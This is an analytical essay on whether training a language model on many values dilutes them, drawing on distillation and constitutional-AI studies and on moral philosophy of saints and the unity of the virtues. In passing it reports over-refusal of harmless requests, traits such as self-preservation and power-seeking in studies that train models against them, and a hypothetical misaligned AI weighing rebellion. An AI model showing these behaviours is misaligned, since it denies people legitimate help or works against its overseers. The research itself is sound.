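The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes using distillation to teach a broad set of values to a model of 501 billion parameters. The model had two teachers. The agentic teacher had learned programming, mathematics, science and search, and the alignment teacher had learned safety, a stable identity, accuracy, instruction-following and helpfulness. Safety and conversation prompts always went to the alignment teacher, and programming and science prompts to the agentic one. For instruction-following and long documents, each teacher was equally likely to supervise an answer.

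| Test | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual reliability) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The student roughly matched the better teacher on most tests, so a network of this size can hold both the values and the skills. The gap between the teachers in factual reliability probably does not reflect a difference in knowledge. Part of the alignment teacher's training rewarded it for declining questions it would otherwise get wrong, and Reflection says this changed which questions the model answered without changing what it knew.

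These results don't show that the separation was necessary, because the comparison didn't include a model trained on everything at once. The separation was also partial, since 58% of the examples in the alignment teacher's supervised stage came from the agentic teacher's data. Reflection found that this overlap made the later distillation faster.

Safety transferred less completely. During reinforcement learning, the alignment teacher's refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, and its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Distillation then lowered refusal by 4.4% and raised compliance by 9.9%. If these changes compound, the student kept less than half of the gain in refusal and recovered most of the lost compliance.

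One of Reflection's early experiments gives more support to the capacity claim. Enlarging the alignment teacher from 100 to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and method, cut unnecessary refusals by 48.7%. Reflection suggests that greater capacity was the reason. But the larger model may have been better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, as Bai and colleagues' larger models seemed to be. It also handled harmful requests correctly 3.1% less often, so part of the drop in refusals could be a general shift towards answering.

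### What separation costs

Mixing takes the fewest resources, since it needs only examples of the task and a sensible weight for them in the loss. Specialists take a lot more. Solar Open 2's twelve teachers have 250 billion parameters each and do not fit on the accelerators together, so the system keeps copies in ordinary memory and swaps in whichever one a prompt needs. Distillation can also erode skills that no specialist covers. According to *Branch and Consolidate*, Nvidia guards against this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier version of the student as an extra teacher.

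Keeping the specialists separate in use avoids distillation but requires a router. Gao and colleagues gave their specialists the correct domain label for every question, so the score of 32.35 includes no routing errors. If a specialist does only as well outside its domain as the starting model did, each misrouted question scores 6.7 points lower on average, and the advantage over the corrected single model disappears once about 17% of questions are misrouted. It would disappear sooner if training had damaged the specialists' other skills. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), each specialist for a kind of image or screen task did best in its own domain and worse than the others elsewhere.

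A separate narrow model may also lack the values that broad alignment training teaches. This matters little for a router that can only output five labels, and much more for an agent that writes and runs code. Narrow training can also teach bad values, as training on the medical advice did. Whether to separate a task therefore depends on how much harm the model's permitted outputs could do.

A single distilled model could have the same problem in a less visible form if it shows its values only on prompts that resemble the alignment teacher's. Reflection calls this "split-braining" and tested for it by placing hard reasoning problems inside ordinary conversations. The models still reasoned well, but they sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved as the alignment teacher would. Reflection gives no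 figures for this. A test more relevant to safety would put a harmful request inside a long programming task, where the prompt resembles the agentic teacher's prompts but the right response is one only the alignment teacher learned.

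## Whether many values weaken one another

The values in alignment training might also compete with one another for capacity. If each value counts as a task, adding values should at some point dilute them, leaving each with less influence on the model's behaviour. Khan's inequality implies that a long list of values is less of a problem if they have a lot in common.

A direct test would train one model on a single value and another on that value plus several more, then compare how well each follows the shared value. Both models should train on the same number of examples of that value because, as Chen and colleagues pointed out, the effect of splitting a fixed training budget can be mistaken for a capacity limit.

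### One general principle or several specific ones

One way to avoid a long list is to train on a single broad principle. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, compared the two approaches using Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which a language model judges answers by written principles, in place of human raters. They chose five traits that they didn't want models to express: a desire for power, for self-preservation or for self-replication, a liking for risk, and insistence on an identity of their own. The procedure had four steps:

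1. A language model wrote questions likely to bring out each trait.
2. Another model wrote two answers to each question.
3. A model with 175 billion parameters chose the better answer, following a principle drawn at random from a list.
4. A preference model learned to predict these choices.

The trait model's list had four principles about each trait, while the general model's list had nine wordings of the idea that an AI should do what is best for humanity. One version of the general model learned from the same questions and answers as the trait model, so those two models differed only in their principles.

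Kundu and colleagues then checked how often each preference model favoured a harmless answer over a risky one, using nine sets of questions about these traits and closely related ones. At 175 billion parameters, the trait model did slightly better on average. The general model came close on some traits but did poorly on self-identity, where it favoured the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity. The general model did better than the trait model on two broader tests, one of harmlessness and one that also covered helpfulness and honesty.

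The general principle worked on the nine sets only at the largest model size. The trait model also improved sharply between 52 and 175 billion parameters, although at 52 billion it could already handle simpler traits such as the desire for power. The smaller models are unlikely to have failed for lack of storage, because the largest training set had 97,706 comparisons, which is under 100,000 bits at one bit each. More likely, they couldn't work out why one answer was worse for humanity than another. The study dates from 2023, so its model sizes are a poor guide to what current models can learn.

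As the trait models grew, they got better at spotting the five traits but worse at the general test of harmlessness. This looks like one value weakening another, but a capacity shortage should ease as models grow, and this loss increased. The general model trained on the same questions showed a similar trend, so the questions may have caused the decline.

Kundu and colleagues did not train a preference model on any of the five traits alone, so their results can't show whether learning all five together weakened any of them.

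### Specialists and generalists in safety

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues came closer to testing dilution in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (2026). They began with a seven-billion-parameter model trained only to be helpful, which gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 harmful requests. They then trained adapters on 1,000 examples each, half ordinary helpful answers and half safe answers to harmful requests. For a broad model, the 500 safety examples covered many categories, such as weapons, cybercrime and misinformation. For a narrow model, all 500 came from one category, either harassment or illegal activity.

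A larger model wrote the safe answers following one of four constitutions. The consequentialist constitution is based on judging actions by their results, the deontological one on duties that hold whatever the results, and the virtuous one on excellence of character and judgement. The subordinate constitution describes an agent that leaves its ultimate goals to humans. Each constitution had three sets of safety examples, which made twelve trained models.

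Narrow training made the models much safer even in categories it left out, an effect Del Pinal and colleagues call emergent alignment. They removed misinformation from the examples about illegal activity, yet the deontological model trained on those examples gave harmful answers to only 15.2% of misinformation requests, down from 90.7% before training. Narrow models were still less safe overall than broad ones under every constitution.

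That overall comparison is weak evidence about dilution, because the broad models were trained on more of the tested categories. A fairer comparison is between a specialist and a generalist in the specialist's own category. If values or topics dilute one another, the specialist should give fewer harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

| Constitution | Harassment: broad model | Harassment: specialist | Illegal activity: broad model | Illegal activity: specialist |
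|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| Subordinate | 10.5 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Consequentialist | 3.8 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| Deontological | 1.0 | 3.8 | 7.2 | 9.8 |

The specialist won once, tied once and lost six times. Its one win was by a single answer, with three harmful answers out of 105 instead of four. The specialists also trained on far more examples from their own category. If the broad examples were spread evenly over the test's six categories, a broad model trained on only about 83 harassment examples, while the harassment specialist trained on 500. Examples from other categories seem to have taught the model at least as much about refusing harassment as several hundred more harassment examples would have, so in terms of the inequality, the categories are highly redundant.

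Several of the differences are small, and Del Pinal and colleagues report one trained model per condition, so the results are better evidence that specialists have no advantage than that generalists are reliably safer.

The experiment also could not have shown a shortage of storage. An adapter of this rank on these matrices has about 27 million parameters. Even at 0.53 bits per parameter, the low figure that Tan and colleagues found for an adapter on attention layers, it could store over 14 million bits. The training set had at most about 460,000 tokens, so memorising all of it would take about 3% of that capacity. A lack of storage might cause dilution with a far larger set of examples.

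The categories are kinds of request. Every model learned from answers written under a ten-article constitution, whether its safety examples covered one category or many, so the study varies the range of requests but not the number of values.

Broad training may have weakened the distinctive outlook of each constitution. Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they would endorse 360 statements typical of utilitarianism (a form of consequentialism), deontology, virtue ethics or deference to authority. The original model and the broad deontological model each agreed with 63% of the deontological statements, while the specialists trained under the same constitution agreed with 96% (harassment) and 94% (illegal activity).

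The broad model seldom rejected deontology, which counts against reading this result as dilution. It disagreed with only 12% of the deontological items, compared with 26% for the original model, and hedged on the remaining quarter. Its agreement with utilitarian items also fell sharply, from 61% to 16%. The consequentialist models did not show the same pattern. The broad one agreed with 82% of the utilitarian items, between the two specialists at 84% and 75%.

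### How training on one value moves others

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether values help or harm one another by training models on one value at a time and measuring the effect on many others. They took the values from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, which earlier work had divided into 211 statements. They kept 66 that a model can follow or break in a single reply, such as giving honest feedback on creative work when the user hopes for praise.

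The experiments used four base models, two with seven or eight billion parameters and two with 30 or 32 billion. In one set of runs, each model was trained on a single value by preference optimisation, using 4,000 pairs of answers. Public preference data contained enough suitable pairs for only 49 of the values. In another set, each model was trained on 5,000 written demonstrations of one value. Each combination of model and method gives a matrix with 49 rows for the trained values and 66 columns for the tested values.

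The tests put two values in conflict. In one scenario, a gardener facing the first frost wants a yes or no on whether to prune roses today. A model that values directness would answer confidently, while one that values caution would admit that the answer depends on local conditions. Liu and colleagues generated scenarios for 2,029 pairs of values and kept 11,188 of them after quality checks. A language model then scored how far each reply supported the tested value.

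Let a be a model's average score on the tested value before training, and a′ its score after training on another value. The effect is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises or stays the same,

G = (a′ − a)/a if it falls.

Suppose the score starts at 0.60. A rise to 0.70 closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so G is 0.25. A fall to 0.45 removes a quarter of the original score, so G is −0.25. An earlier version of the measure divided by 1 − a in both cases, which exaggerated losses on values that a model already followed well. A fall from 0.90 to 0.45 would have counted as −4.5, whereas it now counts as −0.5.

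Training the eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on a value with preference optimisation raised that value by an average of 0.33. Other values changed by an average of 0.18, counting gains and losses alike, which is more than half the size of the intended effect. In the worst case, G was −0.79, meaning that training on one value removed nearly four fifths of the model's support for another.

The test's design makes some of these losses unavoidable. Each scenario offers two actions that support different values, so more support for one value usually means less for the other. If the two scores in a scenario always add up to 1, the average over all scenarios and values stays at 0.5 whatever the training does. The matrix can show which values gain and which lose, but it can't show dilution, in which all values would weaken together.

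A value appears in about 340 scenarios on average, and only five or six of those set it against any particular other value. Direct conflict with the trained value therefore explains little of the change in any one column, and a large loss must come from a wider change in how the model answers.

The side effects ranked in much the same order in small and large models. Liu and colleagues compared whole matrices by rank correlation, which is 1 when two matrices put all the effects in the same order. The correlation ranged from 0.87 to 0.93 between the smaller and larger model of the same family, trained by the same method. Changing the training method made more difference, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.69 for preference optimisation and demonstrations. If capacity determined which values were weakened, a model four times the size should have shown a different pattern. However, rank correlation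 ignores the size of the effects, so all of them could have shrunk in the larger models without changing the correlation.

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the side effects before any training. The similarity of two values' written descriptions was almost useless, with a correlation of 0.05 with the measured effects. Methods based on the model's activations did much better and reached 0.45 at best. One of them, the persona vector, has three steps:

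1. The model writes answers that support a value and answers that oppose it.
2. Researchers average the activations for each group of answers.
3. They subtract the opposing average from the supporting one.

Training on one value tends to strengthen similar values, meaning those whose persona vectors point in nearly the same direction. This is some evidence that values share parts of the model's internal representation, as the redundancy term requires, although a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

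### Side effects of single values

Some side effects are easy to understand once they appear. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models to be averse to risk with money and other resources. They hope that a misaligned but cautious AI system would accept a modest payment for cooperating with people instead of gambling on a rebellion. They defined the target with a utility function,

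u(x) = −e^(−0.01x),

where x is an amount in dollars. An agent with this function values a coin flip for $100 at about $38. It would take a certain $40 over the coin flip, but would turn down a certain $5 for a 75% chance of $600.

Dhoot and colleagues wrote the trait into twelve versions of a constitution. For each model, they trained an adapter to reproduce the behavior of a frozen copy that had the constitution in its prompt, so that the model would behave the same way without the prompt. Where training succeeded, the models expressed more risk aversion and less liking for risk. All four also came to prefer immediate reward more strongly. Changes in other tendencies, such as power-seeking and survival instinct, were smaller or differed between models.

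A preference for a guaranteed reward is close in meaning to a preference for an immediate one, so the training probably carried over from one to the other. That could happen without any value losing capacity. Average scores on a corrected version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original model's. Dhoot and colleagues compared those scores with those of models trained on unrelated constitutions as well, but they compared the preference for immediate reward only with the original model's. Some of the change in that preference could therefore come from this kind of training in general.

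Training a model on good values can have unwanted side effects. Liu and colleagues cite *How value induction reshapes LLM behavior* (2026), in which Arora and colleagues found that training on a variety of beneficial values made models more validating and sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar effect from warmth training. By contrast, in a 2026 study by Jagadeesh and colleagues, also cited by Liu and colleagues, training on specific positive traits improved behaviour across many evaluations.

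If several values each make a model slightly more agreeable, a model trained on all of them could become very agreeable while following each value fairly well. This would most weaken values that call for disagreement, such as correcting bad advice. The cause would be a conflict between values, so a larger model might have the same problem. Tests that cover only the trained values could miss the increase in agreeableness, because they are unlikely to measure sycophancy.

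### Coherent sets of values

Liu and colleagues next trained models on several values at once. They defined the coherence of a set of values as the average cosine similarity between the persona vectors of each pair of values in it (15 pairs for a set of six). To cover a wide range of coherence, they drew 100,000 random sets of six, left out the most extreme, divided the remaining range into four equal bands, and chose 16 sets from each band. They then trained the eight-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each of the 64 sets, with 2,000 preference pairs per value.

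To test how firmly a model held its values, the researchers first asked it to respond to 300 scenarios, each a conflict between one value in its set and one outside it. They then showed it the same request, followed by a reply that went against its values, presented as its own, and a user message saying "Tell me more". A robust model returns to its values instead of continuing to go against them. The score was the share of scenarios in which the model followed its target values in this second test, counting only those in which it had followed them in the first.

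Models trained on more coherent sets of values were more robust, with a correlation of 0.43. Under two other measures of robustness, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.62. Coherence calculated from the written descriptions did not reliably predict robustness (0.12, which could easily be chance). A developer would therefore find it hard to tell from a list of values which ones the model treats as related.

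The study tests the effect of coherence within a set of values. Some sets held up better than others, but every set had six values and 12,000 preference pairs, so the study can't show whether twelve values would hold up worse than six.

It also does not show why coherence helps. Related values may need less capacity because they share more, which would fit the capacity-redundancy inequality. They may also conflict less during training, or they may simply get more practice. If all six values in a set are close to honesty, an example of one is partly an example of the others, so each value is effectively trained on many more than 2,000 pairs. A shortage of storage is the least likely explanation, because memorising 12,000 pairs of 1,000 tokens each would take about 12 million bits, less than 0.1% of what the model can hold at 2 bits per parameter.

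The correlation probably overstates how much coherence matters for ordinary lists. Liu and colleagues took equal numbers of sets from each band, so their sample contained many more unusually coherent and incoherent sets than a random draw would, and a wide spread tends to raise a correlation.

An average can also hide divisions within a set. Suppose six values form two groups of three, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and zero between them. Six pairs then have a similarity of 0.8 and nine have zero, so the set's coherence is 0.32. A set in which every pair has a similarity of 0.32 has the same coherence but no such split. A model might behave quite differently with the two sets. With the split set, for example, it might follow one group of values in some situations and the other group elsewhere.

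Del Pinal and colleagues raise a similar concern about mixing constitutions. Of their broad models, the one trained with the virtuous constitution was safest on cybercrime, and the one trained with the deontological constitution was safest on misinformation. A developer could train one model on the best examples for each category, which might give the lowest rate of harmful answers on familiar requests. Del Pinal and colleagues did not train such a model, but they worry that it would have several half-formed ethical outlooks and behave unpredictably in new situations.

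Liu and colleagues' data could be used to test directly whether training on more values weakens each one. A team could train models on similarly coherent sets of 3, 6, 12 and 24 values and track a few values that appear in every set. In one series of runs, each value would keep 2,000 pairs, so the largest set would need 48,000 of the 196,000 available. In a second series, the total would stay at 12,000 pairs. If the tracked values weaken only when the total is fixed, the cause is too little training on each. If they weaken even with 2,000 pairs each, repeating the experiment on a larger model would help show whether capacity is responsible.

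The amount of training could matter a great deal. Dhoot and colleagues found that the Gemma models learned almost nothing about risk aversion for the first few million tokens and then improved quickly. If other values have a similar threshold, splitting a small training budget among many values could leave all of them below it. The model would then appear unable to hold that many values, when it had only had too little training on each one.

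### Judgement and rules

Developers who worry about long lists can train for general judgement instead of many specific rules. Anthropic's constitution mostly takes this approach. It argues that rules don't anticipate every situation and can lead to bad results when followed rigidly, and that narrow training changes a model's broader picture of itself. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

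These arguments are about how training generalises, not about capacity. The side effects that Liu and colleagues measured support the premise that training on one specific behaviour spreads to others. But their 66 values include both narrow rules and broad judgements, and they don't report which kind spreads further. For example, treating instructions inside a user's document as information is close to a rule, while giving weight to whether an outcome is reversible calls for judgement. Sorting the trained values in their matrices this way and comparing each group's effects on the other values could show whether rules have worse side effects.

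Dhoot and colleagues compared two kinds of constitution more directly. Some described the model's character ("I am risk-averse"), while others gave procedures ("Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control"). The descriptions of character worked better on all four models. Both kinds included the same precise utility function, so the result suggests that describing what the model is like works better than telling it what to do, but it does not show that vague principles work better than precise ones. Adding worked examples of gambles to a constitution usually made the training less effective, especially for the Gemma models.

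Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that specific rules also have advantages. They make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to spot, and a model is harder to talk out of a clear rule than out of a judgement. Anthropic therefore keeps a few absolute prohibitions for cases where a mistake could be catastrophic.

Kundu and colleagues found that the general principle worked well where a capable model could see how an answer related to the good of humanity, but poorly on self-identity, where the connection was unclear. This suggests another use for specific rules, since a developer who cares about such behaviour probably has to name it. The researchers also found that more detailed constitutions gave finer control over particular types of harm.

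A short constitution also leaves more moral decisions to the model that interprets it. When the instruction is only to do what is best for humanity, a language model decides what that means for each pair of answers. Kundu and colleagues consider this a significant drawback because the model's reasoning is opaque. A longer constitution lets people make more of those decisions themselves and check whether the model follows them.

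## The philosophical argument that one trait leaves less room for others

Moral philosophers have also asked whether good character leaves less room for other things, though the limit they have in mind is usually a person's time or attention, not storage. *Moral Saints* (Susan Wolf, 1982) is the best-known statement of this worry. Wolf defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and argues that people should not aim to be one. She writes that the moral virtues, when one person has all of them to an extreme degree, tend to crowd out other good qualities, such as a sharp wit or skill on the oboe.

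Wolf gives two reasons for this. The first is scarcity, since moral devotion uses up time and attention that other interests need. The second is incompatibility, since some good qualities depend on attitudes that a saint can't share. More of a scarce resource can relieve the first problem but not the second.

### A saint's lack of time

The scarcity argument has six steps:

1. A commitment to improving other people's welfare dominates a moral saint's life.
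2. Opportunities to improve it never run out.
3. Any hour spent on something else could have gone to helping people.
4. So a saint will not play the oboe, read Victorian novels or practise a tennis backhand, unless this happens to help others.
5. Some of these interests and skills are good in their own right, and a life without any of them seems barren.
6. So people have good reason not to want to be moral saints.

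Wolf describes the obstacle in step 4 as practical rather than logical, since kindness doesn't rule out playing the oboe. A saint might have learned it before becoming one, or might find that a good golf game brings in a large donation to charity. But Wolf thinks a saint can treat such skills only as happy accidents and can't encourage them for their own sake.

A longer day would not give this saint time for the oboe. Suppose the saint sleeps for eight hours and spends the other 16 on famine relief. If days lasted 48 hours, the saint would still sleep for eight and would spend 40 on famine relief. Someone with a fixed duty of four hours a day could spend all the extra time on other things. The saint has no time for the oboe because the need is unlimited and the saint always puts it first.

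Wolf considers a reading of Kant on which a person is morally perfect if they obey a limited set of constraints, and is otherwise free to live as they like. She objects that any such limit is artificial, because it implies that help beyond that point has no moral worth. She prefers to leave morality unlimited and deny that a morally better life is always more desirable.

The capacity claim needs a similar assumption about priority, that training favours the values. If the training objective gives routing no weight, extra capacity does not guarantee that routing survives, just as the saint would not practise the oboe if the day were longer.

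### Excellences that need a different attitude

Wolf's other argument doesn't depend on a lack of time. She says a cynical or sarcastic wit requires an attitude of resignation and pessimism towards people's flaws. A saint has reason to take the opposite attitude, by looking for the best in people and trying to improve bad situations for as long as there is hope. So a saint can't in good conscience cultivate that kind of wit, or even laugh at a Marx Brothers film.

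Her example of gourmet cooking involves both arguments. The first is about scarce resources, since the labour that goes into an elaborate duck pâté could do more good elsewhere. The second is about attitude. She says that fine cooking, if it can be justified at all, rests on a decision not to weigh every activity against morally better alternatives, and a saint will never make that decision, even with resources to spare.

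The argument is weakest where it assumes that one person can't hold both attitudes. Wolf admits that a saint could have any of the traits she lists without logical inconsistency. A nurse can joke bleakly about patients and still do everything possible for them. The argument needs evidence that one attitude tends to drive out the other, but Wolf's evidence is mostly about what people admire. She says, for example, that people prefer Dickens's blunt and tactless Betsy Trotwood to the unfailingly patient Agnes. That may be true, but it doesn't show which attitudes one person can hold together.

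A stronger form of the argument concerns how a saint would value the interests that remain. A committed utilitarian might set aside some hours for growing roses, reasoning that a rested person does more good. Wolf replies that this gardener must be ready to give up the roses as soon as they stop serving the general happiness, and that a passion held on such terms is weak and rather peculiar. Even with more time for the roses, the gardener wouldn't value them in the direct way that other gardeners do.

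Wolf also considers whether her complaint is only that saints are not well-rounded. An aspiring Olympic swimmer also gives up a great deal, and well-roundedness is not obviously worth more than moral virtue. She answers that one of the swimmer's desires is stronger than the others, whereas the desire to be as moral as possible ranks above other desires and demotes them. The scarcity argument applies to both the swimmer and the saint, so Wolf's case against sainthood in particular depends more on incompatibility than the phrase "crowd out" suggests.

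### Real saints and their pianos

In *Saints*, Robert Adams (1984) replies that Wolf conflates three standards. A saint could be someone whose every action is as good as possible, someone as morally worthy as a person can be, or someone whose life is devoted above all to others' welfare. Adams thinks moral worth is closest to what people mean by sainthood, and he denies that it requires the best possible action every time. In his view, taking a half-hour nap instead of spending the time on moral self-examination doesn't make a person morally imperfect.

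This blocks the inference from step 3 to step 4 of the scarcity argument. A saint could spend an hour helping people instead of playing music, but need not always do so. Adams's example is Albert Schweitzer, who kept a piano while doing humanitarian work in Africa and played it even before he realised that his playing would help him raise money for his mission. Adams adds that saints such as Francis of Assisi and Gandhi were far from bland, and that saints have offended many people by being very truthful instead of very nice.

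Adams's explanation is religious. Wolf's saint faces needs that exceed any possible means of meeting them. Actual saints, in his view, trust in a divine goodness that is more than enough for every need, so they have time for things that don't have to be done.

Adams still accepts some of both arguments. Given the limits of human time and energy, he finds it hard to see how Gandhi or Martin Luther King could also have been a great painter or a world-class violinist. He thinks St Francis would have been held back more by his way of life than by a lack of time. But he thinks these limits belong to particular vocations. He defines saints as people who share in God's interests, and since God may care about art and learning for their own sake, someone like Bach or Aquinas could be a saint too.

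Adams also concedes that a saint would not have painted most of Edvard Munch's pictures. He admires the pictures but doesn't count this against sainthood, because he would not wish the unhappiness they express on anyone he cared about. He accepts that some kinds of excellence are incompatible with sainthood but denies that people should want all of them.

His examples show that exceptionally good people can have other interests. They don't refute Wolf's conditional claim about people whose every action is as good as possible, because he agrees that real saints are not like that. The examples are also a selected group, since dull saints are less likely to become famous.

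The most useful part of the reply, which does not depend on religion, is that playing Bach is part of devotion to good values if that devotion already includes care for art and knowledge. In the capacity-redundancy inequality, this overlap is redundancy. A constitution that lists careful, accurate work among its values may similarly overlap with a narrow task, although the overlap alone would not teach a model five routing labels.

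### When concentrating beats spreading effort

Scarcity makes people choose how to divide their effort, but it doesn't determine which division is best. In *The Well-Rounded Life*, Thomas Hurka (1987) argues that balance among different goods is itself valuable, other things being equal. He separates this from the question of whether aiming for balance brings more or less achievement, which depends on the facts. He uses indifference graphs from economics, where each curve connects equally valuable combinations of two goods. If balance matters, each extra unit of a good adds less value when a person already has much more of that good than of the other.

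Suppose someone has ten hours a week to divide between chemistry and music. The value of a week is their total achievement in the two subjects minus a quarter of the gap between their achievement in each. The numbers below are invented, and the last three columns give the value of each way of dividing the hours.

| Returns to effort | Achievement from 2 hours | 5 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours | Value of 10 + 0 | Value of 8 + 2 | Value of 5 + 5 |
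|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 9 | 7.25 | 8 |
| Diminishing | 5 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 9 | 14.5 | 18 |
| Increasing, then diminishing | 1 | 4 | 11 | 12 | 9 | 9.5 | 8 |

With increasing returns, each extra hour in a subject achieves more than the one before, so it is best to put all ten hours into one subject despite the penalty for imbalance. With diminishing returns, an even split is best. In the last row, progress is slow for a beginner, fast in the middle and slow again near the top, and the best split is eight hours in one subject and two in the other.

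Hurka's conclusion resembles the last row. He thinks most people's best lives involve moderate specialisation in one or a few goods. He calls the loss from spreading effort too thinly the "dilettante's disadvantage" and contrasts it with the "costs of concentration". How much to specialise therefore depends on how returns change with added effort, which can differ between people and subjects.

In *Well-Being and Meaning in Life*, Matthew Hammerton uses Hurka's idea to explain why people disagree about lopsided lives. On his account, well-being depends on both the quantity and the balance of the goods in a life, whereas meaning depends only on quantity. A life with five units each of two goods can be better for the person than a life with three units of one and eight of the other, even though the second life has a larger total and is therefore more meaningful. Hammerton's list of highly meaningful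 lives, all concentrated on one good or a few, includes those of Gandhi and Mother Teresa. His account also offers an answer to Wolf, since their lives may lack balance, as Wolf says, and still be reasonable to choose.

Hammerton also discusses Charles Darwin, whose scientific work was said to have extinguished his early taste for imagination and poetry. Late in life, Darwin reportedly said that if he could live again he would read a few lines of poetry every day. If he was right that this would have preserved the taste, he lost it through lack of practice, not because science took its place. The reading would have taken only minutes a day, a small part even of the three hours that ill health allowed him to work. Developers similarly mix a few examples of an old skill into later training.

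A training budget can also have increasing returns, as it did at first for Dhoot and colleagues' Gemma models. When it does, splitting a small budget among many values is a poor choice even for a model with unlimited capacity.

### Whether the virtues come together

Aristotle held that the moral virtues support one another. In book VI, chapter 13 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he distinguishes natural virtue, such as a child's inborn boldness, from virtue in the full sense. Natural virtue without understanding can do harm, like a strong body that moves without sight and falls heavily. Full virtue needs practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a situation calls for. His argument can be set out in three steps:

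1. Nobody has a full virtue without practical wisdom, because courage or generosity means acting well for good reasons.
2. Nobody has practical wisdom without all the virtues of character, because a bad character distorts a person's view of what is worth aiming at.
3. So anyone who has one full virtue has practical wisdom, and therefore has them all.

On this view, virtues share their most demanding component, so a person who has acquired one already has much of what the others require. Kundu and colleagues' general principle worked similarly, because a model that could judge what was good for humanity did not need separate instructions about most traits.

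Aristotle allows that natural virtues can occur separately, so examples of brave but selfish people do not refute him. He would say that their bravery is not yet virtue in the full sense. But this makes his claim hard to test, because he can reclassify any apparent exception. Step 2 is also a strong claim, because greed might distort someone's judgement about money without affecting their judgement about danger.

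Neera Badhwar keeps a weaker version of the unity thesis in *The Limited Unity of Virtue* (1996). She notes that philosophers who otherwise accept Aristotle's account of virtue typically reject the thesis out of hand (quoted in drmaciver, 2021, *What's up with the unity of the virtues?*). She holds that virtues go together within an area of life but not across all areas, so a doctor might be honest, kind and fair with patients and have none of these qualities at home. She rejects the assumption that practical wisdom extends to every part of a person's life, because people's knowledge and emotional understanding are so limited.

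A person with Badhwar's limited unity resembles the "split-brained" model that Reflection describes as a risk, whose values appear only on some kinds of prompt. In both cases, the virtues or values fail to carry over to a new setting. More experience in that setting might be enough to extend them, so the failure doesn't mean there was too little room for them.

Others go further than Badhwar and argue that virtues can conflict. Philippa Foot, in *Moral Realism and Moral Dilemma* (1983), distinguishes two things this might mean. The first is that justice and charity can require different actions in a particular case, but someone who withholds help only because giving it would be unjust is no less charitable. The second, harder idea is that having one virtue must make a person lack another. A. D. M. Walker discusses this second kind of conflict in *The Incompatibility of the Virtues* (1993).

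Tact and candour are a possible example. Someone who quickly senses that a remark will hurt may become less willing to make it, even when honesty calls for it. But another person might learn to judge when each is needed, which Aristotle thought was the role of practical wisdom. To show that the traits themselves conflict, a study would have to follow people as they became more tactful and find that they became less candid even when candour was plainly best. The matrix of side effects that Liu and colleagues measured does not establish such a conflict either, because a model that favours one value in a forced choice may still hold the other.

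In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) and later essays, Isaiah Berlin rejected the belief that all good things must fit together in one perfect life or society. Complete liberty for the strong, for example, is incompatible with security for the weak. Berlin thought such conflicts followed from the nature of the goods, so greater wealth or better planning would not remove them. His argument is most convincing for goods taken to their limit. A society can have a fair amount of both liberty and security, and a person can have a fair amount of both tact and candour. This is compatible with Aristotle's view that virtue avoids extremes.

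Wolf's scarcity argument would hold even if the virtues were completely unified, because oboe playing and tennis are not among the virtues Aristotle lists. He does list wit, in book IV, but his witty person avoids improper jokes and so might lack the cynical humour that Wolf has in mind.

### The scarcity premise tested on people

Psychologists once seemed to have evidence that self-control, like time, is limited, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. This theory is called ego depletion. In a 1998 study by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, hungry students who had to eat radishes and leave fresh chocolate biscuits alone gave up on impossible puzzles after about 8 minutes, while students who had been allowed the chocolate lasted about 19. If moral effort drew on the same supply, a saint would have less willpower left for practising the oboe.

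Two large replications found little or no such effect. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger et al., 2016) combined results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants. Some participants pressed a key whenever a word contained the letter "e". Others had to avoid pressing it when the "e" was close to another vowel, which takes more self-control. Everyone then did a second task that required ignoring distracting information. The two groups' results on that task differed by 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

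Because this pair of tasks could be criticized as a poor test, Vohs and colleagues (2021) had 36 laboratories use one of two other procedures in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, with 3,531 participants. The planned analysis found a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. With the excluded participants added back, the difference was 0.08 and significant, so a very small effect is possible.

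These results are evidence against the idea that willpower is a supply that runs down within minutes. They do not undermine Wolf's scarcity premise, because an evening spent raising money still cannot be spent practicing. They also concern a supply that is supposed to recover with rest, whereas answering questions does not use up a model's weights.

Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers found positive correlations across many kinds of mental test. These findings might seem to be evidence against scarcity over a longer period, because if skill at languages took up room that mathematics needed, one might expect people who are good at languages to be worse at mathematics than others.

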